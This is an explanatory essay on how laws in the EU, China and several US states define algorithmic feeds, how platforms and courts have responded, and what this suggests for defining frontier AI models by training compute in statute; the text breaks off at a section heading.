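# How laws on algorithmic feeds define their target, how firms respond, and what this teaches about defining frontier AI in statute

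## Feeds, scope definitions and the ways firms respond to them

A recommender system is software that selects or orders the items a user sees on an online service. Social networks, video sites, search engines, online shops and games use them, and the European Union, China and several US states have passed laws regulating them. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by academic and industry specialists, counts more than 75 bills on social media algorithms introduced by legislators in 35 US states in 2023 and 2024. More than a dozen became law, and companies or their trade groups challenged many of those in court.

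Each of these laws contains a scope definition, the wording that determines which products or firms it covers. That wording stays fixed until a legislature or regulator amends it, but the software keeps changing, and the firms that own it can adjust in response to the definition. Legislators who want to regulate the most capable AI models face the same drafting problem with less experience to draw on, so they can learn from the record of feed laws.

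### How a feed is built

Moehring and colleagues describe four stages in building a feed. The platform first removes items that break its rules. It then picks a much smaller set of candidates that might interest the user. Because it may be choosing from billions of items, it has to check each one quickly and crudely. Next it scores every candidate. Finally, it reorders them for other purposes, such as breaking up a run of similar posts. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), issued in a dispute over California's feed law, contains a similar account of the systems at Meta, TikTok and YouTube. The sequence of stages can vary. X (2026), formerly Twitter, documents a pipeline that removes spam and violent posts after ranking.

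Scoring relies heavily on personal data. The system takes in signals about the user, such as what she liked, replied to or watched to the end, and a machine-learning model turns them into predictions. Each prediction is the probability that this user will do a particular thing with this item. Meta's filings in the California case write them as p(like), p(comment) and p(video completion). X's model predicts fifteen actions, among them blocking the author and reporting the post. A formula, which engineers call a value model, combines the predictions into one number:

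score = w₁ × p(action₁) + w₂ × p(action₂) + …

Each w is a weight. On X, likes and reposts carry positive weights while blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones, so a post the user would probably report ranks lower. The system sorts the candidates by score and shows her the top ones. Some companies train a neural network to produce the score directly, though the company still decides beforehand how much each kind of past behaviour counts.

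X also uses personal data before it scores posts. To find posts from accounts the user does not follow, it converts her history and every post into lists of numbers and retrieves the posts whose lists best match hers. A law that covered only the ordering of posts would miss this step, which uses her history to choose which posts will be ordered.

### The same five posts in two orders

A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. A personalised feed chooses or orders items using data about the particular user or device. Suppose a user called Ana opens an app at 8 p.m., and five accounts she follows have each posted one video since the morning. She usually finishes climbing videos and rarely finishes the news. The app's formula gives a weight of 1 to a like, 2 to a completed video and −10 to a report. (Ana and all the figures are invented.)

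| Video | Posted | p(like) | p(completion) | p(report) | Score | Place by time | Place by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local news | 19:50 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.22 | 1 | 5 |
| Cousin's birthday | 19:30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 | 1.10 | 2 | 3 |
| Football highlights | 18:00 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.70 | 3 | 4 |
| Climbing | 15:00 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0 | 1.85 | 4 | 1 |
| Prank | 09:00 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 1.20 | 5 | 2 |

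The climbing video scores 1 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.80 = 1.85 and goes to the top. The news drops from first place to last. The prank video rises to second even though a 4% chance of a report lowers its score by 0.40. Another user who followed the same five accounts would get the same chronological feed as Ana but probably a different personalised one.

A feed can also be algorithmic without being personalised. If the app sorted the five videos by their total likes across all users, a formula would still set the order, but the formula would not use any information about Ana in particular.

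The key term in EU law is profiling, which means automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict aspects of a person, such as her interests or behaviour. Ana's p(completion) is such a prediction, while sorting posts by time involves no prediction about her.

Firms have a commercial reason to prefer the personalised order. Platforms funded by advertising earn more when people stay longer, and longer stays also yield more data for targeting the advertisements. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users of X to the chronological or the algorithmic feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. The opposite switch lowered it by 0.06, which is too little to rule out chance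 at the usual 5% level. X's algorithm both reordered posts and added some from accounts the user did not follow.

A firm may still resist a feed law in good faith. Chronological feeds reward accounts that post constantly, and Moehring and colleagues cite research in which such feeds raised users' relative exposure to abuse and untrustworthy content. Chronological order also makes little sense for a service like Netflix or Spotify.

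### The parts of a scope definition

California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, also known as SB 976, illustrates most of the parts of a scope definition. The object is the thing the law describes, here an "addictive feed". The full definition, as quoted by the US District Court for the Northern District of California, covers a website or app, "or a portion thereof", that recommends, selects or prioritises multiple pieces of media generated or shared by users, based on information provided by the user or otherwise associated with the user or her device. The verb "select" covers the choice of candidates as well as their ranking. The phrase "or a portion thereof" matters because one app usually contains several recommender systems, such as those for the main feed, the sidebar and suggested accounts.

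The trigger is the fact about a firm that brings it under the law. Under California's Act, the trigger is offering an addictive feed as "a significant part" of the firm's service.

Exceptions remove cases that the object would otherwise cover. California needed one for feeds like Ana's chronological feed, because the app builds it from the list of accounts she follows, which is information she provided. The Act excludes that feed by excepting media from a creator whose posts the user "expressly and unambiguously" requested. Other exceptions cover search results and private messages, among other things.

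California's definition sets no numerical threshold for when a duty applies and relies instead on the word "significant". The EU's Digital Services Act, a broad law on online platforms, reserves some of its heaviest duties for very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The Act also defines its target more broadly than California does. The law firm William Fry, in *For You AI Recommender Systems and the Digital Services Act*, quotes its definition of a recommender system as a "fully or partially automated system" that a platform uses to suggest or prioritise information. This includes a feed sorted by total likes, which California's definition does not cover.

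The duty is what a covered firm must do or refrain from doing. A California operator may not give an addictive feed to a user it knows is a minor unless it has verifiable parental consent. Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires a very large platform to offer at least one option that does not use profiling. The duty is separate from the scope, but a firm will consider them together, because the more a duty costs, the more it is worth spending to get outside the definition.

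### Four ways to respond

Tim Wu, a law professor, bases his account of compliance on that kind of calculation. In *When Code Isn't Law* (2003), he argues that people who find a law burdensome can invest in changing it, through lobbying or litigation, or in avoiding it. He divides avoidance into evasion and "avoision", a word he takes from the legal scholar Leo Katz. Evasion lowers the odds of punishment for breaking the law, as a radar detector does for a speeding driver. Avoision exploits the difference between a law's goals and the limits written into it. Repealing a law relieves every regulated firm, including those that spent nothing on the campaign, whereas a firm that avoids the law by redesigning its product can keep the advantage to itself.

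Firms facing feed laws have four responses open to them, and Wu's categories help to keep them apart.

A firm can contest the law in court, as Meta, TikTok and Google did in California, where a judge refused in August 2026 to suspend the feed provisions while their cases continue. A lawsuit differs from evasion because the firm makes its argument in public, its feed still fits the definition while the case runs, and it must obey if it loses. Delay may well be worth money to the firm, particularly if a court halts enforcement in the meantime, but that decision is the court's rather than the firm's.

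A firm can change its product or its corporate structure so that the definition no longer applies. Sometimes legislators hoped for that change. For example, a platform that stops using personal data to rank teenagers' feeds falls outside California's definition because it has given up the practice. In other cases the change is circumvention, and the test below is needed to tell the two apart.

Minimal compliance means staying within the definition and doing what the law's wording requires, but in a form that few people will use or that changes little. It is related to what McBarnet (2006), in *After Enron Will "Whiter Than White Collar Crime" Still Wash?*, calls "creative compliance", which keeps to the letter of the rules. Defaults make it effective. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, 76% of participants had been using the algorithmic feed, X's default, although the chronological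 feed was one tab away. Many of them may have preferred the algorithmic feed, but a platform that adds an alternative without changing the default can still expect most people to keep using the default.

Design can push them harder. The Digital Services Act's *Recital 67* describes dark patterns as practices that "materially distort or impair", on purpose or in effect, people's ability to make autonomous and informed choices. The words "in effect" relieve a regulator of having to prove intent. They also mean that minimal compliance can turn into breach. A Dutch court used the term for Meta's practice of switching users back from the feed they had chosen, as the newsletter Tech and Social Cohesion reported in *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?*

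Breach means that a covered firm fails to do its duty, whether openly or while trying to escape detection or punishment. Software can help here too, as in Wu's main case, music file-sharing, where programmers built networks with no central distributor for copyright owners to pursue. Copyright law still applied to the people who copied the songs, but it was hard to enforce against millions of them one by one.

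### A test for circumvention

A firm's change counts as circumvention if the regulated practice is still largely in place and the rule's wording no longer covers it.

Suppose a law covers feeds that rank posts using "data from the user's account", and the company behind Ana's app switches to ranking with a history tied to her phone instead. This is circumvention, because Ana sees almost the same feed as before but the law no longer covers it. (California's drafters blocked this route by naming the user's device.) If the company had switched to sorting by time, the practice would have ended. If it had only renamed the feed, the law would still apply, and the company would be in breach unless it met the duty. A service that the definition never covered has not circumvented the law, though it may have exposed a gap.

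It is harder to decide which practice the law regulates. Wu gives the example of someone who becomes an alcoholic instead of a crack addict. He has evaded the drug laws if their purpose is to prevent addiction, but complied with them if it is to keep people off crack. The same argument applies to feed laws. Suppose Ana's app dropped personalised ranking and played the most popular videos without a pause. Someone who thinks the law is about personalisation would call that compliance, while someone who thinks it is about products that keep children watching would say that little had changed. Moehring and colleagues think that personalisation is the wrong target and would rather legislators addressed the maximising of predicted engagement.

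The legislature's stated findings, read together with the object it chose to regulate, are the best guide to the practice it meant to target. They will not settle every case, and where they leave room for doubt, calling a firm's response "circumvention" is a judgement the firm can fairly dispute. The term also applies only to what firms have done. A loophole in a statute is a drafting fault and does not show that any company has used it.

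### Frontier models and training compute

A frontier model is a highly capable general-purpose AI model, able to write, program and answer questions across many subjects. A developer can't tell from the phrase "highly capable" whether a statute covers its model, so most current statutes use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). For a language model, a common estimate is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

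Training compute is a proxy for capability, much as personalisation is a proxy for compulsive use. A drafter can describe compute and, in principle, someone can measure it, but people are worried about capability. In both fields, a small number of large companies design the regulated product, hold the figures a regulator would need, and can afford lawyers to study every word of a definition. How platforms responded to feed laws is therefore some evidence, though imperfect, of what AI developers might do. A platform can change the feed for one country's teenagers and change it back a week later. A developer that wants to keep a model under a compute threshold has to decide before using most of the training compute, which happens before anyone outside the company sees the model.

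## What to define: a technique, a set of features, a service or a company

A legislature that wants to regulate feeds must decide what to define. The European Union and China chose a technique, the automated selection or ordering of information. California and New York chose a narrower one, selection or ordering that uses data about the user. Florida described services with certain features, and Arkansas described services and companies with a certain purpose. Florida and Arkansas restrict who may hold an account and do not regulate the feed itself, but their definitions had to cover many of the same apps as the other laws.

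### Any automated ordering: the European Union and China

Article 3(s) of the EU's Digital Services Act defines a recommender system broadly. The definition covers automated suggestions and rankings on any online platform, whether or not they are personalised. It expressly includes search results, and a closing phrase adds systems "otherwise determining the relative order or prominence of information displayed", such as those that order goods on a marketplace. Software that sorts posts by time also determines their order, so on a plain reading even a chronological feed is a recommender system.

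The main limit on the definition in Article 3(s) is the term "online platform", which the Act uses for a service that stores material supplied by its users and makes it available to the public at their request. On that reading, the definition excludes a service like Netflix, which shows only films it has licensed or commissioned, even if its home page looks like a feed. It also excludes private messages, because they don't go to the public. To fall outside the definition, a social network would have to leave the ordering entirely to human editors or stop hosting users' posts, and neither is an easy product change.

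The EU can use such a broad definition because the duty it triggers is light. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. The heavier duty in Article 38, to offer an option without profiling, applies only to very large platforms.

China's 2022 provisions on algorithmic recommendation list techniques instead. Article 2 covers services that provide information to users with any of five kinds of algorithm: those that generate or synthesise content, push personalised items, rank and select, filter search results, or schedule and make decisions. Scheduling algorithms include software that assigns orders to delivery riders, so the provisions cover more than what most people would call feeds. The list ends with the Chinese equivalent of "and so on", so the provisions can also cover techniques the drafters didn't name.

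That leaves a firm little room to avoid coverage, since replacing personalised recommendations with a popularity chart would only swap one listed kind of algorithm for another. Human editing is again the clearest way to avoid it. In China, though, whether a service is covered matters less than whether it must file its algorithms with the regulator, which depends on a narrower test.

### Ordering that uses personal data: California and New York

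California's SB 976 and New York's SAFE for Kids Act, both from 2024, define "addictive feed" in much the same words, including the phrase "media generated or shared by users". New York leaves out California's reference to information that the user provided. Both definitions cover feeds that select media based "in whole or in part" on data about the user or her device, so a feed that otherwise depends on popularity still counts if it uses a little viewing history.

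The definition ignores how the app presents its videos, so autoplay and endless scrolling have no bearing on whether a feed is "addictive".

A platform can most easily avoid the definition by ranking minors' feeds by popularity instead of by data about them. A less obvious option is to make the videos itself. Because the definition refers to media "generated or shared by users", the platform could then arguably keep using as much personal data as before to choose which videos to show.

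### A list of features: Florida

Florida's HB 3, enrolled as the Florida House of Representatives' *An act relating to online protections for minors* (2024), bans accounts for children under 14 and requires a parent's consent at 14 and 15. It applies to a "social media platform", which has to meet four conditions:

1. It lets users upload content or view the content or activity of other users.
2. Its users under 16 spend enough time on it to pass a numerical test.
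3. It uses algorithms that "analyze user data or information on users to select content for users".
4. It has at least one of five "addictive features": infinite scrolling, push notifications about the user's account, displayed counts of likes or shares, autoplaying video, and live-streaming.

The definition excludes a service whose "exclusive function" is email or direct messaging.

The structure matters more than any single item. In logical form, a service is covered if it has

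user content AND heavy use by under-16s AND selection from user data AND (scrolling OR notifications OR counts OR autoplay OR live-streaming).

Because the conditions are joined by AND, a firm can escape the definition by failing any one of them. The fourth condition lists five features joined by OR, so a platform must give up all five to fail it. Removing infinite scrolling doesn't help if the platform still sends notifications. Some of the features are also ordinary. Banking and newspaper apps send notifications, for example, so the fourth condition probably excludes few services by itself.

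The third condition is harder to avoid meeting than in California, although it looks like the easiest of the conditions to avoid. A platform meets it by using user data to select content, whatever the age of the user who receives it. On a plain reading, a platform that turned off personalisation for teenagers would still meet the condition if adults kept it. A firm might launch a separate, unpersonalised app for teenagers, since the definition applies to each "online forum, website, or application", though no firm is known to have done this in response to HB 3. Even a chronological feed may meet the condition, because the app needs the list of accounts a user follows to choose the posts. That list is "information on users", and Florida has no exception for it, though whether looking up a list counts as analysing it is open to argument.

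### Florida's definition in court

Two trade groups, NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), challenged HB 3 under the First Amendment. Their members include Google and Meta. Snap, which owns Snapchat, belongs to NetChoice. A plaintiff who challenges a US law before the state has enforced it must show that the law is likely to cause injury. The groups failed to do so at first. Judge Mark Walker found, in a ruling quoted by CBS News, that they had not produced evidence of an actual or imminent injury to a member that the law was likely to cover.

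So the groups had to argue that the definition covered their own members. CCIA and NetChoice's *First Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) concluded that Snapchat "appears to satisfy" every condition. It argued that notifications were enough to meet the fourth, and that the exclusion did not apply because messaging was one of the app's primary uses but not its "exclusive function". The groups also pleaded that YouTube was "likely covered", though the company could not be certain because it did not normally measure use the way HB 3 required.

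Less than a month later, the Florida Attorney General (2025) sued Snap, alleging that the company had acknowledged in other litigation that the law applied to it. The press release *Attorney General James Uthmeier Takes Legal Action Against Snapchat* accused Snap of "openly defying Florida law". The trade groups' complaint had been more guarded, but it did state that Snapchat was not barring Florida children under 14. Florida alleged the breach while the law's validity was still in dispute. Snap asked the judge to pause the suit until the trade groups' case was over, or to dismiss it, according to CBS News' *Snap Inc. asks judge to pause or dismiss Florida lawsuit*. MediaPost's *Judge Won't Order Snap To Comply With Florida Social Media Restrictions* reported that Walker declined to order Snap to comply.

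Walker also blocked enforcement of the disputed parts of HB 3 in June 2025. The Eleventh Circuit appeals court suspended his injunction that November and overturned it on 14 October 2026 by a 3–0 vote (White 2026, *Florida wins key ruling allowing it to enforce a law*). Florida can now enforce the law while the case continues in the trial court.

Florida's definition of its target helped the state on appeal. US courts apply strict scrutiny to laws that regulate speech because of its content, and such laws usually fail. Content-neutral laws need only serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. In the November order in *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Uthmeier*, Branch (2025) reasoned that HB 3 was probably content-neutral because it defined platforms "by reference to a form of expression, not a subject matter". The judge also noted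 that the law had no exemptions for news, sports or entertainment.

The trade groups objected that Disney+ and Hulu had many of the same "addictive" features. Branch replied that the definition excludes streaming services whose users can neither upload content nor view other users' content or activity, and that a legislature need not deal with every part of a problem at once. The groups' more fundamental objection was that a law applying partly because minors spend a long time on a service could equally apply to page-turning novels or absorbing video games. The appeals court accepted that protecting minors from social media addiction is an important interest, which answers the objection for this law but sets no obvious limit on future laws.

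A court can still block a law whose definition is neutral. Walker had also thought HB 3 neutral, but he blocked it because he saw ways to address addiction that would burden speech less. The appeal also did not decide whether the definition's wording is too vague. The groups claimed in their complaint that HB 3 is unconstitutionally vague, but they did not seek an injunction on that ground.

### A service defined by its purpose: Arkansas

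Arkansas lost its defense of the Social Media Safety Act (Act 689 of 2023) on two grounds, one of which was vagueness. The act required social media companies to verify the age of every account holder in the state and to get a parent's consent for minors. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Griffin* (2023), the US District Court for the Western District of Arkansas blocked the act the day before it was due to take effect. The court struck it down permanently on 31 March 2025 in a second ruling of the same name.

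The Act had two overlapping definitions. A "social media company" was one that let people create a profile "for the primary purpose of interacting socially with other profiles and accounts", post content, view other people's content and interact with them. A "social media platform" was a service with "a substantial function" of connecting users so they could interact socially. The Act excluded services whose "predominant or exclusive function" was direct messaging.

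Neither definition referred to algorithms or personal data, so a service could not have avoided the Act by changing its feed. It might have done so through one of the exclusions, such as the one for companies that offered only subscription content that users follow "unilaterally", meaning without the other person having to accept. A social network could have tried to qualify by allowing little besides one-way following. But that exclusion had an exception for short clips of "dancing, voice-overs, or other acts of entertainment", which reads very much like a description of TikTok.

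Other exclusions depended on the company rather than the product. A firm was exempt if it offered cloud storage, among other services, and earned less than a quarter of its revenue from a social media platform. The court observed that this exempted Google, and therefore YouTube. Whether YouTube had to check a teenager's age thus depended partly on Google's sales of storage to businesses, which have no bearing on what she sees on the site. The Act also excluded smaller businesses, measured by revenue, and the court noted that this exempted Parler, Gab and Truth Social. By contrast, the Eleventh Circuit described Truth Social as "just as likely as Instagram to be affected" by Florida's restrictions, as quoted in MediaPost's *Florida Social Media Restrictions Likely Constitutional, Court Rules* (2026).

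#### What the court found vague

A US law is void for vagueness if people of ordinary intelligence have to guess at its meaning, or if it gives officials so little guidance that they can enforce it arbitrarily. The court applied a strict version of the test because Act 689 carried criminal penalties and affected speech. It also drew on Supreme Court precedent to explain that a law is vague when it is unclear which fact has to be proved, not when that fact is just hard to prove.

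"Primary purpose" failed on that point. The Act did not define the phrase or specify whether the purpose that counted was the user's in opening the account or the company's in offering the service. "Substantial function" and "predominant function" were also undefined. Many apps combine private messages with public posts, and the Act provided no method for deciding which function was predominant.

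Arkansas replied that any ordinary person could tell that the Act covered Meta, Twitter and TikTok. The court was more concerned with companies that could not tell whether they were covered, including Nextdoor and Pinterest. People on Nextdoor, an app for neighbourhoods, can talk to one another or just read local notices. Pinterest is mainly for collecting images and ideas, though users can follow each other and comment. The court could not tell whether the main purpose of a profile on either was social interaction or, say, "finding a reliable plumber or planning a wedding". Arkansas asserted that Nextdoor was covered but did not explain why, and it did not mention Pinterest.

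The third was Snapchat, on which the state's expert witness and its attorney disagreed. David Boyle, a senior director of products at Snap, first thought the app was exempt. He became unsure when he read a news report in which one of the Act's co-sponsors claimed that it specifically targeted Snapchat. At the hearing in August 2023, the court asked Tony Allen, an expert on age verification whom Arkansas had called as a witness, whether the Act covered Snapchat. He said that Snapchat met the definition because of its "primary purpose", provided it was large enough. Later in the hearing, the state's attorney told the court that the state's official position was that Snapchat did not meet the definition, also because of its "primary purpose".

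Arkansas tried to fix this before the final ruling. It argued that Snapchat was "different from a traditional social media platform" because the app had no public comments and suggested connections from the user's phone contacts. The court replied that these features did not match any exemption in the Act. Arkansas also argued that courts, not expert witnesses, should interpret statutes. The court agreed, but held that the legislature still had to supply explicit standards. It noted that "three people possessing, the Court assumes, at least ordinary intelligence" could not agree, although all three were apparently on the enforcement side.

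The disagreement is strong evidence that the wording was unclear about a case the drafters should have foreseen, since Snapchat was among the most popular apps with teenagers. The court noted that economic regulation and civil penalties face a less strict test, so a definition by "primary purpose" might still survive in a different kind of statute. Act 689 would have failed even with better wording, because the court also found that it restricted speech based on its content and was not narrowly tailored.

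Arkansas has appealed, according to NetChoice's (2026) brief to the Eighth Circuit. The legislature has also tried a different definition in a later law, Act 901, which includes a condition that the platform earns its revenue "primarily through user engagement". This time coverage was "not disputed", according to the court's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025), which listed Snap, Pinterest and Nextdoor among the companies covered but still blocked the law. NetChoice was still fighting Arkansas's social media laws in October 2026, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice To Court* (2026).

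Snapchat's position in Arkansas and Florida depends largely on the word "predominant". Arkansas excluded services with a "predominant or exclusive" messaging function, which required someone to weigh Snapchat's functions against each other. Florida excluded only services with an "exclusive" messaging function, so one public tab is enough to make a service ineligible for the exclusion.

### Four products under five definitions

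Suppose a large social media company offers four separate apps in the EU, China and the four US states. Each app sends notifications and is popular enough with under-16s to pass Florida's numerical test.

- The For You feed plays users' videos, chosen from each viewer's history.
- The following feed shows posts from accounts the user follows, newest first.
- The messaging app is mostly private chat, with a tab of public stories chosen from each user's history.
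- The AI feed plays videos made by the company's own model and chosen from each viewer's history. Users can't upload, comment or see what anyone else has liked.

The answers below are readings of the texts, except where the table names someone who took that position about a real product.

| Product | EU | China | California and New York | Florida | Arkansas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For You feed | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered; the trade groups pleaded that YouTube probably was | Covered, according to the state, for TikTok; YouTube exempt |
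| Following feed | Covered | Probably covered, as ranking | Not covered, because of exceptions | Arguable | Covered if its main purpose is social |
| Messaging app with stories | Stories covered, private chat not | Stories covered | Stories covered if a "significant part" of the service | Covered; the trade groups pleaded this for Snapchat | Disputed on the state's own side |
| AI feed | Probably not covered | Covered | Probably not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

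Every definition can cover the For You feed, which most people have in mind when they talk about addictive algorithms. The definitions differ on the Following feed. Europe's includes it because software sets the order, and Arkansas's can include it because people socialise there, but neither reason depends on personalised ranking.

The AI feed is the hardest case to classify. In California and New York, coverage depends on whether its videos are "media generated or shared by users". If the company's model makes them without any request from a user, the natural reading is that users did not generate them. The viewer's history may influence what the model produces, but supplying data is not the same as generating a video. If users write the prompts and publish the results, the videos probably do qualify, since a person who makes a video with an AI tool has generated it in much the same sense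 as someone who uses a camera. The word "shared" is harder to apply. If the company adds a repost button, a reposted clip has been shared by a user, and a regulator could argue that the feed now selects shared media. The company could answer that the feed is selecting from its own library and would have shown the clip anyway.

Small product changes would alter the results elsewhere too. If the company showed like counts on the AI videos, viewers could arguably see the "activity of other users", which would meet Florida's first condition. If it moved the AI feed into its main app, the European definition would apply. That app hosts users' material, and Article 3(s) refers to "specific information" without requiring that a user made it. China's provisions cover the AI feed in any form, since Article 2 lists both generating content and pushing personalised items.

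If the law's concern is personalised feeds that keep children watching, a company that replaced users' videos with AI-generated ones to fall outside the American definitions would be circumventing the law. No firm is known to have done this for that reason. The gap still matters because the drafters included the words about users to describe social media as it was at the time.

### What each choice gains and costs

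A definition based on a broad technique is the hardest for firms to escape. They have little reason to redesign a product to avoid Article 3(s) when almost any automated ordering would fall within it. But the definition also covers search boxes and shop listings, so a legislature can attach only mild duties to it unless it adds a second, narrower test, and disputes would then be about what meets that test.

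If a law covers a technique only when it uses personal data, engineers know clearly what to change. This approach suits a legislature worried about personalisation better than one worried about compulsive use.

Anyone with a phone can check for features. A parent can see whether a video starts by itself, but not how the app selected it. A list of features also helped Florida persuade two courts that its law was content-neutral. But lists go out of date, and Florida's fourth condition is hard to escape mainly because it includes features that a great many apps have.

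Defining a service by its purpose comes closest to what legislators worry about, and a firm can't easily change that purpose by adjusting its software. In Arkansas, though, whoever had to enforce the statute was left to work out what the word meant. A definition by purpose needs at least to specify whose purpose counts and what evidence would prove it.

If a law defines its target as a company, coverage is easy to establish from the company's accounts, and the law can stop a firm from escaping by moving a feed from one app to another. But coverage can then depend on business unrelated to the feed, as it did with YouTube's exemption. A US court may also question the reason for exclusions that appear to pick out particular firms. In its first ruling, the Arkansas court said the state seemed to have "selected a few platforms for regulation while ignoring all the rest", which made the court suspect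 the law was about content.

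## Writing the exceptions: California's personalised-feed law in court

Without its exceptions, California's definition of an addictive feed would cover search results and a plain list of posts from accounts the user follows. The exceptions therefore largely determine what a platform may show a teenager whose parents have not agreed to a personalised feed. Meta, TikTok and Google have challenged the rule itself, arguing that the First Amendment protects their choice to use personal data to arrange posts.

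### Seven exceptions and the feeds they allow

California's Health and Safety Code section 27000.5 lists seven exceptions, which can apply "alone or in combination with one another". (The list in the August 2026 court order skips number 5 and omits the last exception, so the numbers here are the statute's.) Suppose Ana is 15 and lives in California, and her parents have not consented.

1. The first exception is for information that the platform does not persistently associate with Ana or her phone, as long as it does not concern her earlier interactions with other people's media. The app could read her rough location when she opens it, show what is popular nearby and then forget where she was. It could not track which videos she finishes and choose the next ones to match, even if it wiped the record when she closed the app.
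2. Search terms are excepted if the platform does not persistently associate them with her. Ana can search for climbing videos and get them, but the app can't remember the search and fill tomorrow's feed with climbing. California Assembly staff described an earlier version of the bill that put search terms in the first exception. There, a search for someone whose video she had just watched might have failed the condition about earlier interactions.
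3. The platform may use privacy and accessibility settings that she has chosen, technical information about her device, and signals from the device about whether she is a minor. It could favour captioned videos if she needs captions, and hold back adult material.
4. It may show media that she "expressly and unambiguously requested", whether a specific item or everything from a particular creator. She can also ask it to block such media or move it up or down. The platform may not mix in other information about her unless the Act permits it elsewhere, and audio and video must not play automatically.
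5. Direct, private messages between users are excepted, with no limit on the data that the app uses to order them.
6. The app may offer the next item in a sequence that already exists and comes from a single source, again without autoplay. After part two of a climbing course it can offer part three.
7. The last exception is for any selection that is necessary to comply with the Act or its regulations. Without it, a platform that gave Ana a different feed because it knew her age might be choosing media on the basis of information about her.

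The section also entirely excludes services where users interact only through commercial transactions or consumer reviews, and services that run a feed mainly for cloud storage.

A platform could still use these pieces to build Ana a fairly full app, with a search page, her messages and a feed of the accounts she follows. It could sort that feed by each post's total likes instead of by date, because doing so uses no further information about her. It could also add a page of the most popular videos in the country, which needs no exception because nothing about Ana affects what is on it.

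The opening words of the definition don't mention autoplay, but exceptions 4 and 6 depend on it. If the videos in Ana's following feed start by themselves, the feed loses exception 4 and becomes an addictive feed, because the app built it from her list of accounts. The page of popular videos is outside the definition, so on a plain reading its videos can autoplay. California therefore treats an automatic stream of strangers' most popular videos more leniently than one from people Ana chose to follow, which is hard to reconcile with a law about compulsive use.

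Exception 4 has another gap, because it mentions specific media and creators but not subjects. If Ana asks to see fewer posts about dieting, she has not named a creator or an item, and her request is not obviously a privacy or accessibility setting either. Meta's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) uses this gap to argue that the Act inhibits the company from demoting posts that some teenagers find upsetting, whether Meta makes that decision itself or a teenager's settings call for it. The first half of the argument is weak, because a platform can demote a post for every minor under exception 3. The second half has some basis in the text. A policy counsel at the Tech Justice Law Project, which supports the Act, says the Act lets platforms "better personalize feeds based on users' preferences", but exception 4 doesn't clearly cover a preference about a topic, as it would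 have if the drafters had added "or subject".

The section's definition of "user" excludes the operator and anyone acting as its agent, which strengthens the reading that videos made by a company's own AI model fall outside the law.

### The trade group's challenge

Besides the ban on addictive feeds without parental consent, two of the Act's provisions rely on the definition of an addictive feed. One limits children by default to an hour a day on such a feed if a parent has allowed it. The other gives parents a control that switches the child's default feed to one that doesn't use personal data. NetChoice sued in 2024 to block these and other parts of the Act. According to Courthouse News, NetChoice's complaint treated both feeds with names like "For You" and those with names like "Following" as the companies' own expression.

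The case depended heavily on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a Supreme Court decision from earlier that year about Texas and Florida laws that limited how platforms moderate content. The Supreme Court reasoned that a platform engages in expression when it compiles other people's posts according to its own standards, much like a newspaper editor. In a footnote, it left open whether this applies to feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online". The decision also made it harder to win a facial challenge, in which a plaintiff asks a court to strike down a law for everyone. In an as-applied challenge, the court decides only whether the law is valid for a particular plaintiff.

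In December 2024, federal trial judge Edward Davila refused to block the feed provisions. He found that NetChoice had not shown that most of the feeds covered by the Act were expressive, and he doubted that a feed based only on a user's past activity conveyed any message. He blocked two other parts of the Act, which restricted notifications to minors and required platforms to publish annual figures. The Ninth Circuit appeals court then suspended the whole Act while it considered NetChoice's appeal.

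On 9 September 2025, a three-judge panel mostly agreed with Davila in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, with Nelson (2025) writing the opinion. The panel held that NetChoice could not bring the as-applied challenge on behalf of its members, because whether a personalised feed is speech depends on how each member's algorithm works. It left that question undecided. NetChoice had named six platforms that it thought the Act covered but had described how only YouTube, Facebook and Instagram worked. Nelson placed algorithms on a spectrum. Those that carry out human editorial directions are more likely to be expressive, while those that simply give users what they appear to want probably are not.

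The facial challenge failed for a related reason. NetChoice had to show that the Act's unconstitutional applications substantially outweighed its constitutional ones, which meant surveying every kind of service the Act might cover. Nelson wondered whether those included ESPN, the *Wall Street Journal*'s website, Chess.com and Airbnb, and conceded that current doctrine might make the task unrealistic. The breadth of California's definition thus helped protect the Act, because a law aimed at three named apps would have given the challengers far fewer applications to describe.

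NetChoice also argued that the Act was unconstitutionally vague. Nelson answered that the word "addictive" did not make it vague, because the statute defines an addictive feed without using that word or a synonym. He found "no uncertainty" about a feed that only lists posts from accounts a user follows. It might sometimes be hard to tell whether a platform had also used other information about the user, but the criterion was clear. Arkansas lost on this point because its law left unclear whose "primary purpose" counted. California uses the same phrase, but only in the exclusion for cloud storage, and NetChoice did not explain why it was standardless there.

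NetChoice argued that the exclusion for shopping and consumer-review sites made the whole Act depend on the content of speech, which would have triggered strict scrutiny. Nelson called it "a close question" but rejected the argument, comparing the exclusion to rules on commercial solicitation, which the Supreme Court treats as content-neutral. Excluding a category of website can therefore put the rest of a statute at risk, even when the exclusion is uncontroversial.

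NetChoice did win on the Act's requirement that platforms hide like and share counts from minors by default. Nelson considered this a restriction on a particular message, since a platform could show a post but not say how many people had liked it. He found that it probably failed strict scrutiny because California could have encouraged voluntary filters instead. Florida's HB 3 also mentions like counts, but only to help identify which platforms it covers. The court left in place California's default setting that kept minors' posts visible only to their connections, and it declined to rule on age checks that would not begin until 2027.

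### The companies' own suits

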